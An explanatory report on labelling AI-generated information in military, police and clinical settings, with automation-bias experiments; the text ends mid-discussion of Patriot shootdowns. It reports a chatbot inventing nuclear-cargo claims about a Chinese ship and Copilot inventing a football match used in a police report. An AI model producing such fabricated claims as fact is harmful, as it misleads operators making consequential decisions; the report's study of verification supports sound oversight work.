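# Labels on AI-generated information in high-stakes operations, and how well people verify what they mark

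## What does it mean to label AI-surfaced information, and why would an operator need it?

Many professionals now see evidence only after an AI system has processed it. Software finds vehicles in satellite pictures, sorts medical scans by urgency, summarises police records and drafts intelligence reports. AI-surfaced information is information that an AI system has detected, selected, ranked, summarised or drafted before a person sees it. The operator is the person who must then decide or act on it in the course of duty, such as an analyst, commander, police officer, pilot or clinician. A decision-support system is software that gives the operator detections, rankings or recommendations but leaves the decision to them.

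Some organisations label AI-surfaced information with an icon, a border or a line of text, hoping the operator will check it before relying on it. Whether operators do so can be tested, and psychologists have run experiments on closely related questions since the 1990s. Two incidents that became public in 2026 help show what a label could and could not have changed.

### The Chinese cargo ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report went round the US military according to which a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN in September. The finding was false. Pieced together from CNN's account and the outlets that relayed it, the chain ran like this:

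1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The underlying intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and the like, and returned a wrong answer about the cargo, as Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out. The analyst did not spot the mistake, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.
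3. The analyst used AI a second time, to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes this as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable.
4. The analyst circulated the report, and officials took it for regular intelligence.
5. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.
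6. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely. They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off.

This account comes entirely from four anonymous people who spoke to CNN, and the other outlets add almost no reporting. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites all four for the move towards an interception but only two for the boarding party. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The chatbot had access to classified holdings, which suggests it was a government system, but the two kinds may differ little. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

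The military has neither confirmed nor denied the episode. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The closest thing to an official reply came from an unnamed Defense Department official in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, who declined to discuss specific intelligence reports but said the department remains committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since asked for inspector general investigations. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released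 does not independently establish what happened. The account is best read as credible but unconfirmed.

### What a label would have added

Officials seem to have learned of the chatbot's role only when they looked more closely. So either the report had no label showing its origin or nobody noticed one, and no published account mentions one.

If the report had carried the line "This product contains AI-generated content", a commander reading it would have had a reason to call the analyst before the aircraft took off and ask where the claim about nuclear components came from. That call could have been very valuable. But the commander would have learned nothing about the cargo from the label, because an accurate report would carry the same line. To find the error, somebody had to check whether the manifest and the intercepts supported the conclusion, or find other evidence of what was in the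 hold.

The line would also have covered two very different uses of AI. The chatbot supplied the central factual claim, while an AI tool arranged text in a house format, which is harmless when the text is right. If an organisation puts the same mark on both, its readers cannot tell whether AI supplied a claim or only formatted it. In this case the formatting also did some damage because, as Schuler observes, the familiar layout apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

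A bare mark may shift a reader's judgement only slightly. In an invented example, a headquarters receives 1,000 reports in a month. AI had a hand in 400 of them, of which 8 are seriously wrong, and people alone wrote the other 600, of which 6 are seriously wrong. A reader who knows nothing about a report's origin should put the chance of a serious error at 14 in 1,000, or 1.4%. A reader who sees the mark should raise that to 8 in 400, or 2%. The mark is informative, but 392 of the 400 marked reports have no serious error. A reader who checks every one of them will nearly always find nothing, and can easily learn to stop checking. This weakening of attention to a repeated sign is called habituation.

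The analyst had typed the question and read the answer on the chatbot's screen, so they knew without a label where the claim came from. They were the person closest to the evidence, and they still passed the claim on. This is a reason to expect less of labels, which can inform only people who don't already know the source. Those people usually work further down the chain, with less access to the evidence and less time.

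CNN's sources gave some reasons why an analyst might behave this way. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the CNN report, says some older intelligence officials think AI adds pressure to produce and distribute reports faster. Several sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools without enough questioning, and one said the error was not an isolated one. These are insiders' impressions, without counts to support them, and complaints about younger colleagues are common in any profession. The spread of the tools is better documented. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for giving three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models "at all classification levels", according to the memo as quoted by Hindustan Times. But officials told CNN that the government has no single standard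 for verifying what the tools produce.

### The football match that never took place

A British police force had a smaller version of the same problem. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police prepared an intelligence report for Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a local body that advises on safety at sports grounds. The group was considering whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should be allowed to attend a November match at Aston Villa, and it decided that they should not. The police report's evidence included an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that had never taken place.

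In January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, wrote to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into common office software. He said that until shortly before the letter, he had understood that it came from a Google search.

The official record is firmer here than for the ship, because the head of the force admitted the error in writing to Parliament. The claim would also have been far easier to check. Anyone with a list of West Ham's fixtures could have disproved it in a minute or two, without a security clearance or any knowledge of AI. Checking the claim about the ship required access to intercepts and the skill to interpret them.

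A label might have helped the chief constable more than the safety group. Whoever used Copilot presumably knew that they had, but this information was not passed up with the text, so Parliament received a wrong explanation of the mistake. A label on the passage would have let the force trace the error to its source at once. Labels have this benefit even if readers never check labelled items more carefully.

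It is less clear that a label would have kept the match out of the report. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the affair for the Home Secretary and found that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence in favour of a ban. People who want a claim to be true are reluctant to test it, whether a person or an AI produced it.

### From source to reader

In both cases a language model wrote a false statement. AI can be involved much earlier in the process, and the opportunities for checking differ from stage to stage. For example, a satellite picture of a harbour might be on its way to a commander who must decide whether to stop a ship.

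| Stage | What an AI system may do | What a person can check there |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draw a box round a shape and classify it as a cargo ship of a certain type | Look at the picture itself, or at a picture from another sensor |
| Ranking | Put this picture near the top of a queue of several hundred | Sample the pictures at the bottom of the queue |
| Summary | Condense the detection, shipping records and intercepts into a paragraph | Read the underlying records and look for what the paragraph leaves out |
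| Drafting | Write an assessment of the cargo and set it in the standard format | Trace each claim to a record that supports it |
| Release | Usually nothing, since a supervisor signs | Ask the analyst which records they opened |
| Use | Sometimes recommend an action | Ask for further evidence, or delay the decision |

The original evidence gets harder to see as the item moves down the table. The analyst at the detection stage has the picture on the screen, while the commander has a paragraph about it, perhaps with a reference number, and would need another person's help to see the original. Labels usually go on the finished product, so they reach the reader least able to act on them alone. A label can also be added earlier, for instance to the box around the ship, but then someone has to copy it into each new document that incorporates the old one, which nobody did in the police case.

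If a system ranks the one important picture 400th and the analyst stops at 50, the analyst misses it, yet there is no false statement to label. Psychologists call this an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. The ship and the football match are closer to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong automated advice although contrary evidence is available. Labels on output address commission errors at best, so an organisation worried about omissions has to have someone check what the system passed over.

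Outdated data can cause another kind of error. The senators' letter also refers to reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike in Minab, Iran. If those reports are right, the error was in the system's input, and someone who checked the output against the same data would have found no discrepancy.

### Kinds of label

People use "AI label" for marks that carry different information. An origin label shows that AI produced all or part of an item, but not whether the item is correct. An origin label that is a fixed visual sign, such as an icon or a border, is called an emblem. One example is the border that a US intelligence agency puts around "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). A review-status label shows whether someone has checked the item, and who. A reliability display shows how likely the system, or one particular output, is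 to be right, often as a percentage.

In the ship case, an origin label would have shown officials that a chatbot had a part in the report. A review-status label reading "not reviewed by a second analyst" would have identified a missing step that they could order at once. A reliability display might have been the most helpful or the most harmful, because it could have shown a low figure for an uncertain answer, but a chatbot can also attach a high figure to something it has made up.

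A review-status label is also only as reliable as the review behind it. The ship report could defensibly have been labeled "Reviewed by an analyst", because an analyst had read the chatbot's answer and sent it on.

### Approving, rereading and testing

The word "verification" covers at least three different acts. Much of the disagreement over human checks on AI comes from people using it for all of them.

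Approving an item means that someone with authority accepts it, by signing it or pressing a button. This settles who is responsible. The person can do it in a second, without examining the item.

Rereading means reading through the system's output to judge whether it is clear, coherent and plausible. It catches contradictions, garbled names and claims that clash with what the reader already knows. It is poor at catching false statements that fit their context, which language models are good at producing. For example, it is plausible that a Chinese ship would carry suspicious cargo near Iran during a war over Iran's nuclear ambitions, or that two football clubs have played each other before.

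Independent verification means checking a claim against evidence that did not pass through the AI system. For the football match that is a fixture list, and for the ship it is the original manifest, the raw intercepts, or a photograph of the loading. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not count, and a second report that agrees with the first does not count if its writer used the same chatbot answer. Independent verification is usually the slowest of these acts and often needs access that the reader lacks, but it is the only one that could reliably have exposed either error.

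The Defense Department official's phrase "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" is compatible with any of the three. The senators went further and asked that tradecraft standards, the professional rules for analysis, ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". That demand is about results, so it can't be met by signing or labelling.

### What the evidence has to test

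The main psychological reason to doubt that people will test a machine's claims is automation bias, the tendency to use automated advice instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. An operator may know that the system makes mistakes and still accept its answer without doing the work they would otherwise have done.

The case for labels then rests on two claims, that a label makes people check more and that it makes them catch more errors. A study can support either claim without the other. Operators who see a label might spend twice as long on an item but only reread it, so checking goes up while the false cargo stays in the report. Or they might open no more sources than before but reject marked items more often out of distrust, and so stop some errors.

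An experimenter has to measure both how much operators check and how well they catch errors. The sources people open and the time they spend on them show how much they check. Measuring how well they catch errors requires knowing the right answers, for instance by making some of the system's outputs wrong on purpose. The test must also include correct outputs, because an operator who rejects everything with a label will catch every labelled error but also throw away every labelled output that was right. Researchers call accepting wrong output over-reliance and rejecting right output under-reliance. A label can reduce over-reliance simply by increasing under-reliance, which would be a bad result for a commander dealing with a real nuclear shipment.

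## Which labels are in use, and what does each one tell the reader?

The best-known military label for AI-surfaced information comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US armed forces and government. In early June 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced that NGA had adopted what he called a template, a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". The main public account is Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, a trade-press report on his talk. Whitworth suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to use such a label routinely.

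### The NGA template

Whitworth described the products inside the border as "100 percent machine-generated" and said that no human hands took part. But he also mentioned a matrix in the template that shows whether a machine did the exploitation or the dissemination. Exploitation means working out what is in the image, such as two destroyers at a pier, and dissemination means sending that finding to the people who need it.

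These two descriptions aren't quite consistent, because the matrix would always look the same if machines did everything in every product. NGA may also put the template on products where a machine did only one of the two steps, or Whitworth may have been speaking loosely. Outsiders can't tell which, because the agency declined to release a picture of the template or its full wording. The difference matters to a commander because software that only distributes an analyst's finding can't miscount the destroyers, though it can send the finding late or to the wrong address.

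Whitworth meant the label for the president, the secretary of defense and the combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or field. He wanted them to know about the machine's role so that they could "assess and possibly ask additional questions". This aim is modest and probably realistic, since presidents aren't expected to examine satellite images themselves. But if no analyst has worked on the product, none can answer those questions from memory. Someone has to examine the image from scratch, so the label helps only if there is time for that.

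A reader who knows how NGA uses the template also learns that nobody has checked the product. The words "machine-generated" don't convey this by themselves, because in ordinary English they also describe a detection that software made and an analyst later confirmed. A reader outside the agency could easily assume that somebody had checked it.

Software also writes the annotation. An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the disclosures are "auto-generated based on included information". Analysts don't have to remember to add the label, but it is only as accurate as the record of how the product was made.

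Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, took over in November 2025. In April 2026 she told a House subcommittee that analysts use software to detect objects automatically, and that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (*Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, 2026). In a May speech she promised a new framework for the agency's use of AI, including its governance (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT*, 2026). Neither source mentions the template, so it is unclear whether NGA has kept, changed or dropped it. If NGA has kept it, commanders will probably see it on a growing share of what they read, which makes them more likely to stop noticing it.

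### Accredited models and targeting software

NGA also discloses information about the models behind its products. Two weeks before the template became public, Whitworth (2025) announced in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that the agency had set criteria for a "model card", a standard description of an AI model, and had accredited its first two models. One is for NGA Maven, the agency's programme for finding objects in imagery.

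A commander who hears that a model is "accredited" still needs to know the level of accreditation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, the transcript of an earlier public conversation, Whitworth described a pilot with four levels. At the lowest, NGA reviews documentation, staff certification and the training regimen. The second level adds a review of the training data. Assessors don't compare the model's outputs with its inputs until level three, so a model could be accredited at a lower level without that check. In his keynote, Whitworth did not give the level of the two accredited models.

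No public source documents a comparable emblem at another intelligence agency, or an origin label inside targeting software. The obvious place to look for an origin label is Maven Smart System, which combines detections, maps and information about available weapons. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that Maven informs the person who may authorise a strike of "levels of confidence". These would indicate reliability, though he did not explain whether the confidence is the model's or an analyst's. He said in May 2025 that the agency's models produced millions of detections a day. An origin label might add little inside the system, because the people working with these detections know that software made them. The label becomes informative when a detection leaves the system and enters a briefing.

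### US intelligence directives

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, sets the rules for such briefings. Its directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), requires agencies to inform recipients, "such as through a watermark", when they receive data that the agencies' AI has "produced or substantially influenced". The directive was technically amended soon after it was issued (ODNI, *Intelligence Community Directives*).

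The directive allows exceptions where operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent a notice. It also does not cover AI that is free to the public, if the agency has not modified the tool, uses it on the same terms as the public and follows applicable law and policy. The directive therefore requires no notice from an analyst who lawfully drafts an unclassified passage with a free chatbot, but it may require one from a colleague who does the same with an internal copy of the same model.

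The older sourcing directives could be more useful for verification, although they were not written for AI labels. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires a numbered endnote wherever a specific judgement depends on a source. The endnote has to identify the source precisely enough for a reader to find it, and should point to the most original source suitable for analysis. The directive also requires descriptions of a source's quality, and strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole.

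If the report on the Chinese ship had met this standard, its claim about nuclear components would have had an endnote pointing to the manifest or a particular intercept. A reader with access could have checked the claim against that record, and an analyst who had to write the endnote might have noticed that no record supported it. An endnote that named the chatbot instead would have neither benefit. It would be only an origin label, and the reader would still have to find the evidence.

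A supplementary standard that ODNI signed on 2 December 2024 standardises citations of open-source and commercial information, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network. It sets out how to cite AI-generated reports, classification models and generative AI, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data, AI Services Guidelines*. Citing the AI source helps to trace an error, but it can't replace citing the underlying record.

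ODNI's *ICD 203* sets the general standards for analysis. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, counts five analytic standards and nine tradecraft standards in it. Under the directive, analysts should describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methodologies behind a judgement. These could reasonably include an AI model. The directive also has a scale of words for uncertainty, on which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%.

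These words describe the analyst's judgement about the world, but they are easy to confuse with a reliability display, which describes the system. Suppose an analyst writes that a ship is "very likely" to be carrying centrifuge parts because a chatbot's summary of the intercepts was emphatic. The reader takes this to mean a probability of at least 80%, but nobody has measured how often that chatbot misreads intercepts. If it does so one time in three, the analyst had no basis for the phrase.

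### Police reports in California

California has the most detailed labelling law for a single kind of operational document. Its Senate Bill 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers police reports that officers write with AI. The usual tool transcribes audio from the officer's body camera and drafts a narrative, which the officer edits.

The law requires the report to state that AI wrote it fully or in part and to name the AI program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and record who used the tool and which footage it worked from.

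The California label combines an origin label with a review-status label. The officer is in a better position to check the draft than most readers of AI-surfaced information, because they were at the scene and can compare it with their own memory. That comparison counts as independent verification if they make it carefully and before the draft influences what they remember, but a signature can't show whether they did.

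The duty to keep the first draft may prove the most useful part. A defence lawyer who obtains both versions can see what the officer changed and compare the draft with the footage. A police department could also search thousands of reports for officers who sign drafts without changing a word. This would not prove carelessness, since some drafts are right, but supervisors would know whose reports to sample.

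### Labels for clinical models

In medicine, the most developed labels describe the AI model and how well it performs. Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label in 2020, using a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, as their example. The label covers the model's purpose, the patients it was developed on, its measured performance, directions for use and warnings.

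This page gives clinicians information that no emblem does. As a hypothetical example, it might report that 20% of the patients a model flags have sepsis. A doctor who gets ten alerts should then expect about two to be correct, and would be wrong to treat all ten patients based on the alerts alone. The doctor can't tell from the page which two are correct, and the figure may not hold in a hospital with different patients.

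A US regulation, first finalised by the federal health IT office around the turn of 2024, made a similar idea a requirement for certified health-record software. Developers who supply predictive tools with their software must give users access to 31 "source attributes". These include the model's intended use, its input features, cautions against unsuitable uses, tests of validity and fairness, and the schedule for updates. "Source" here means the origin and basis of the model, so the attributes don't show a doctor what led to a particular prediction, such as the blood test that raised one patient's score.

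In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider deregulation of health software. Developers must still meet them unless a final rule removes them. Even if the requirements stay in force, developers don't have to show the attributes next to each prediction, so a clinician in a hurry may never open the page that contains them.

### The EU's transparency rules

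Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the broadest labelling law, but it doesn't cover most of the operators discussed here. The Act as adopted in 2024 set it to apply from 2 August 2026. Providers of generative AI must mark their output in machine-readable form, so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. In November 2025 the European Commission asked for systems already on the market to get more time to meet this requirement. Organisations that use AI must also disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

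Several exemptions matter for high-stakes work:

- The whole Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
- The disclosure duties don't apply where the law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes.
- The duty to disclose text covers only text published to inform the public. An intelligence report that stays inside a police force or goes to a closed advisory group falls outside it.
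- Published text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or had editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

Because of the last exemption, a reader can't conclude that a person wrote unlabelled text. It may be an AI draft that somebody reviewed.

A voluntary code of practice is meant to help organisations comply. The Commission published the first draft in December 2025. It proposed a common EU-wide icon, with a two-letter mark such as "AI" to be used until the icon was ready. It also proposed distinguishing content generated entirely by AI from content that AI had only assisted with. That distinction would give readers some idea of how much AI contributed, but the draft did not propose showing how reliable the content was.

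### Notices in office software

Most professionals see AI labels more often in ordinary software than in official documents. Microsoft's Copilot, which produced the nonexistent football match cited by West Midlands Police, displays a warning that AI-generated content may be incorrect. ChatGPT has a similar warning under its text box. Each warning is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong.

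In IBM's Carbon, a public set of design rules for business software, designers put a small "AI" badge on the field, table or panel that AI filled in. The user can click the badge for an explanation of how the system reached the result. If the user overwrites a value, a button for restoring the AI's version replaces the badge. Unlike a line at the bottom of the screen, the badge shows the reader which parts of a form came from AI. It is an origin label, but the designer can include a reliability display or a list of sources in the explanation.

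### How the labels compare

The table covers what each scheme discloses to the reader. "Not public" means that no public description settles the point.

| Scheme | AI origin | Share of AI work | Human review | Reliability | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGA template | Yes | Partly, by step | None, according to the director | Not public | Not public |
| Directive 505 notice | Yes, with exceptions | No | No | No | No |
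| Directives 203 and 206 | Only where the analyst cites AI | No | No | Of sources and judgements, in words | Yes |
| California SB 524 | Yes, with the program's name | No, only "fully or in part" | Yes, the officer signs | No | In the agency's records |
| Model Facts | Yes | Does not apply | No | Yes, for the model as a whole | Training data and inputs |
| US source attributes | Yes, when the user opens them | Does not apply | No | Yes, for the model as a whole | Training data and inputs |
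| EU Article 50 | Yes, with exemptions | Proposed in the draft code | Reviewed text is exempt | No | No |
| Copilot's notice | Yes | No | No | General warning only | Not in the notice |
| IBM's Carbon badge | Yes | By field or panel | Partly, when a user overwrites a value | If the designer adds it | If the designer adds them |

None of these schemes gives the reader all five kinds of information. The intelligence directives are strongest on sources, which an operator needs to verify information independently, and the clinical labels are strongest on measured performance. The schemes with the most visible marks mostly disclose origin, which is easier to provide. An organisation can print "AI-generated" on a document without testing anything, while a reliability figure requires a study and a source list requires someone to find the sources.

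### When people and AI write together

A single label works best on a product made entirely by AI, but much of the work now combines human and AI contributions. In California, an officer who asks AI to tidy one paragraph has to use the same statement as an officer who accepts a four-page draft. Directive 505 instead sets a threshold, "substantially influenced", but does not define it, so agencies might disagree about whether it covers a machine translation that an analyst relied on.

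Marking each passage separately, as IBM does with fields on a screen, gives the reader more detail, but someone must decide when edited text no longer counts as AI text. Suppose a system drafts the sentence "The suspect reached for a dark object in his waistband", and the officer changes "dark" to "black". If any edit removes the label, a reader will think the officer wrote that the suspect reached for something. If the label stays until the officer has replaced every word, it may remain on a sentence whose meaning is entirely the officer's own.

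An analyst may write every word of an assessment after asking a chatbot which of 300 documents were worth reading. A label on the text would then seem unnecessary, although the chatbot's selection determined which evidence the analyst saw. NGA's matrix at least accounts for machines doing different steps, and it would be more useful for this kind of work if it included selection and ranking.

### When the label stays behind

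A border that labels a product as AI-generated informs only readers who see the whole product. If a staff officer copies one sentence from an NGA report into a slide, the border isn't copied with it. A commander who reads "two launchers moved overnight" can't tell from the slide that software did the counting. Staff officers normally build briefings by copying sentences, so the label can be lost without anyone meaning to hide it.

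Sometimes the rules separate a claim from its sources. An intelligence report can contain a "tearline", with a version below it for readers with less access. Directive 206 puts the source endnotes above that line and requires agencies to remove them from anything they release to the public. In an emergency, an agency may send out a report without complete sourcing and reissue it up to 30 days later. All of these provisions have good reasons, such as protecting an informant's life, but the reader of an urgent report may have the least help with checking it, and the reissued version may arrive long after the decision.

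US rules for classified documents require a short mark, such as "(S)" for secret, at the start of each paragraph, so anyone who copies a paragraph usually copies its mark too. An agency could mark AI-written paragraphs the same way. This would preserve the label in the common case where someone copies a whole paragraph, but not when they paraphrase or copy half a sentence. Hidden data in an image file is a weaker safeguard because a screenshot doesn't copy it.

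### When the label is wrong

In the spring of 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began putting the label "Made with AI" on images. Photographers soon complained that it was appearing on their real photographs. One, the former White House photographer Pete Souza, found it on his picture of a basketball game and suspected that a change in Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it.

Meta's system looked for standard signals that editing programs write into an image file. Some programs wrote such a signal even when a photographer had used AI only for a small retouch, such as removing a speck of dust. Meta then labeled these pictures as made by AI, although the signal showed only that AI had been used on the file. In July 2024 it changed the wording to "AI info" and acknowledged that the old label had not always matched people's expectations. In September, for images that people had only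 edited with AI, it moved the label into a menu, where fewer viewers would see it.

Someone could also avoid the label on an entirely synthetic image by stripping out the signals before posting it. A viewer who relied on the label might then have doubted Souza's photograph and trusted the synthetic image.

An automatic label on intelligence could go wrong for similar reasons. Suppose software sharpens a genuine satellite picture of a missile launcher, and the processing record lists this step as AI generation. A commander who sees the mark may discard good evidence, or lose an hour while an analyst confirms the picture. If the record leaves out an AI detection step, the product arrives unmarked and the commander may assume an analyst found the launcher. An adversary who can alter the record could cause either mistake on purpose. An agency can test for these errors by comparing a sample of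 marked and unmarked products with their full processing histories, but NGA has not published an error rate for its template.

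## What did experiments on automation bias find when people knew the advice came from a machine?

In the classic experiments on automation bias, participants knew that a machine was advising them. They worked with a cockpit computer or a monitoring program, and many still followed incorrect messages. A label that marks information as AI-generated gives readers the same knowledge, so there is little reason to expect the label alone to prevent such errors.

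### A false fire message

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulated "glass cockpit", in which computer displays replace most of the old dials. The automation failed several times in ways that a pilot could detect from other instruments, for example by loading a wrong setting. The pilots missed a little over half of these failures. Such misses are called omission errors.

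The simulator also displayed a message that an engine was on fire, without any of the other signs of a fire. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. Yet the pilots said in the debriefing that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. About two thirds of them remembered at least one other sign, such as an abnormal reading, that the simulator had never shown.

The false memories are a problem for any organisation that relies on operators to report their own checks. A pilot who sincerely reports looking at the other instruments may be wrong, and so may an analyst who ticks a box to confirm they consulted the original intercepts. A log of the records the analyst opened would be better evidence.

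Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But when they looked at the pilots' own attitudes afterwards, those who felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. It is unclear whether feeling accountable makes pilots careful or careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

### Students with and without an aid

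The pilot study had no group flying without automation, so it can't show how many failures the pilots would have missed without it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick dealt with this in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the design in detail.

Eighty students performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their symbol passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The eight trials included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

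The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could miss events and give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. That is much more information than an origin label gives. A student who believed the gauges whenever they conflicted with the aid would have made no commission errors.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The report also gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, which is inconsistent with that average. On the six wrong instructions, the aided students followed the aid an average of 3.92 times, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

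The students followed the aid when it was wrong even though they didn't think it was infallible. It announced 94% of events, but they estimated that it announced only about 81%. Students who gave higher estimates of its failures tended to make fewer errors, but this may be because students who checked more also noticed more failures.

Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map also made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. These students seem to have left the monitoring to the aid, even though the experimenters had told them that the aid might fail.

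### Knowing the source and being reminded of it

A defender of labels could reply that people can know something in general without thinking of it when it matters. An officer who knows that the military uses chatbots may still not wonder whether one supplied the paragraph in front of them, and a label would remind them as they read.

In the student experiment, the aid's messages had their own quarter of the screen, so the students could see where each instruction came from as they read it. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction for half of them, and this made no difference to their errors. The radiologists discussed below also saw the supposed AI's suggestion next to the case they were judging. People can therefore rely far too much on a machine's advice even with a reminder in front of them as they read it.

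But these experiments can't measure the effect of a label, because no group received the same wrong messages without knowing that a machine had sent them. Students who thought a human instructor was sending the instructions might have followed all six. In that case, knowing the source would have prevented some errors, and the published figures would include only those that remained.

The officials in the Chinese cargo ship case apparently took the chatbot's report for ordinary intelligence. A label would have told them something new, so they might have reacted more strongly than a student in an experiment who had already seen dozens of messages from the same aid. The experiments are better evidence of how people treat the tenth or hundredth labelled report, when they know that AI is involved and have other work to do.

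Checking was also far easier in the laboratory. The gauges were on the same screen and could be read at a glance, while an officer who doubts a report may need to find an analyst and wait for an answer. Students taking part for course credit had less reason to be careful than a commander does, but the professional pilots shut the engine down too, in a situation that could kill them in real life.

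### What happens to attention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered the most influential explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review that covered aviation, medicine and the military. In this literature, complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, while automation bias concerns what people do with its advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the review as attributing both to how people allocate limited attention.

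Suppose an analyst has to process 300 vehicle detections in a shift while also writing a briefing. The analyst can compare each detection with a picture from another sensor. The software is right 97% of the time, and the analyst starts by checking every detection.

If errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that the first thirty checks find none. Each check has taken time away from the briefing, which the analyst can see is unfinished. So the analyst begins to check every second detection, then only the odd-looking ones. This can happen without a conscious decision, because people tend to direct their attention where it seems to be needed.

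From then on the analyst has less evidence about the software, because errors in unchecked detections usually go unnoticed. The software still seems to be doing well, so the analyst's trust stays high or rises, and checking declines further. An error the analyst notices can reverse this quickly, since trust tends to fall more after a noticed failure than it rises after a success.

Competing work greatly affects how well people catch automation failures. In a 1993 experiment that Parasuraman ran with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people missed many failures of an automated engine monitor when they also had to steer and manage fuel, but caught nearly all of them when watching the monitor was their only task. People are also more likely to defer to an output that is hard to corroborate independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in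 medical education.

When the software then makes a mistake, the analyst's response depends on the type of mistake. If the software fails to mark a vehicle, the analyst may take the absence of a box to mean that nothing is there. Alberdi (2009) gives the example of a radar screen on which a computer highlights targets of interest. Even an experienced operator may miss an unhighlighted target that they would have found without the computer.

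If the software instead marks a bus as a missile launcher, the analyst can go wrong in at least three ways:

- They don't open the second picture, or they look at only part of it.
- They see that the second picture shows a bus, but give more weight to the software and assume that the picture is old or blurred.
- They look straight at the bus without taking in that it contradicts the detection.

A label could plausibly help by sending an analyst to the second picture. It is less clear how it would help an analyst who has already looked at that picture and misread it, because people can look at the right evidence for a long time and still see what the machine's advice led them to expect.

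### Missiles and the Patriot shootdowns

In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Mary Cummings used the retargeting of Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight as one example of where automation bias can arise. An operator must choose which missile to send to a new target, and software can either list the missiles that can reach it or recommend one. A recommendation saves time, but Cummings warned that people who receive a computer's solution tend not to look for information that contradicts it.

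She also discussed the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a Patriot battery destroyed the aircraft, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

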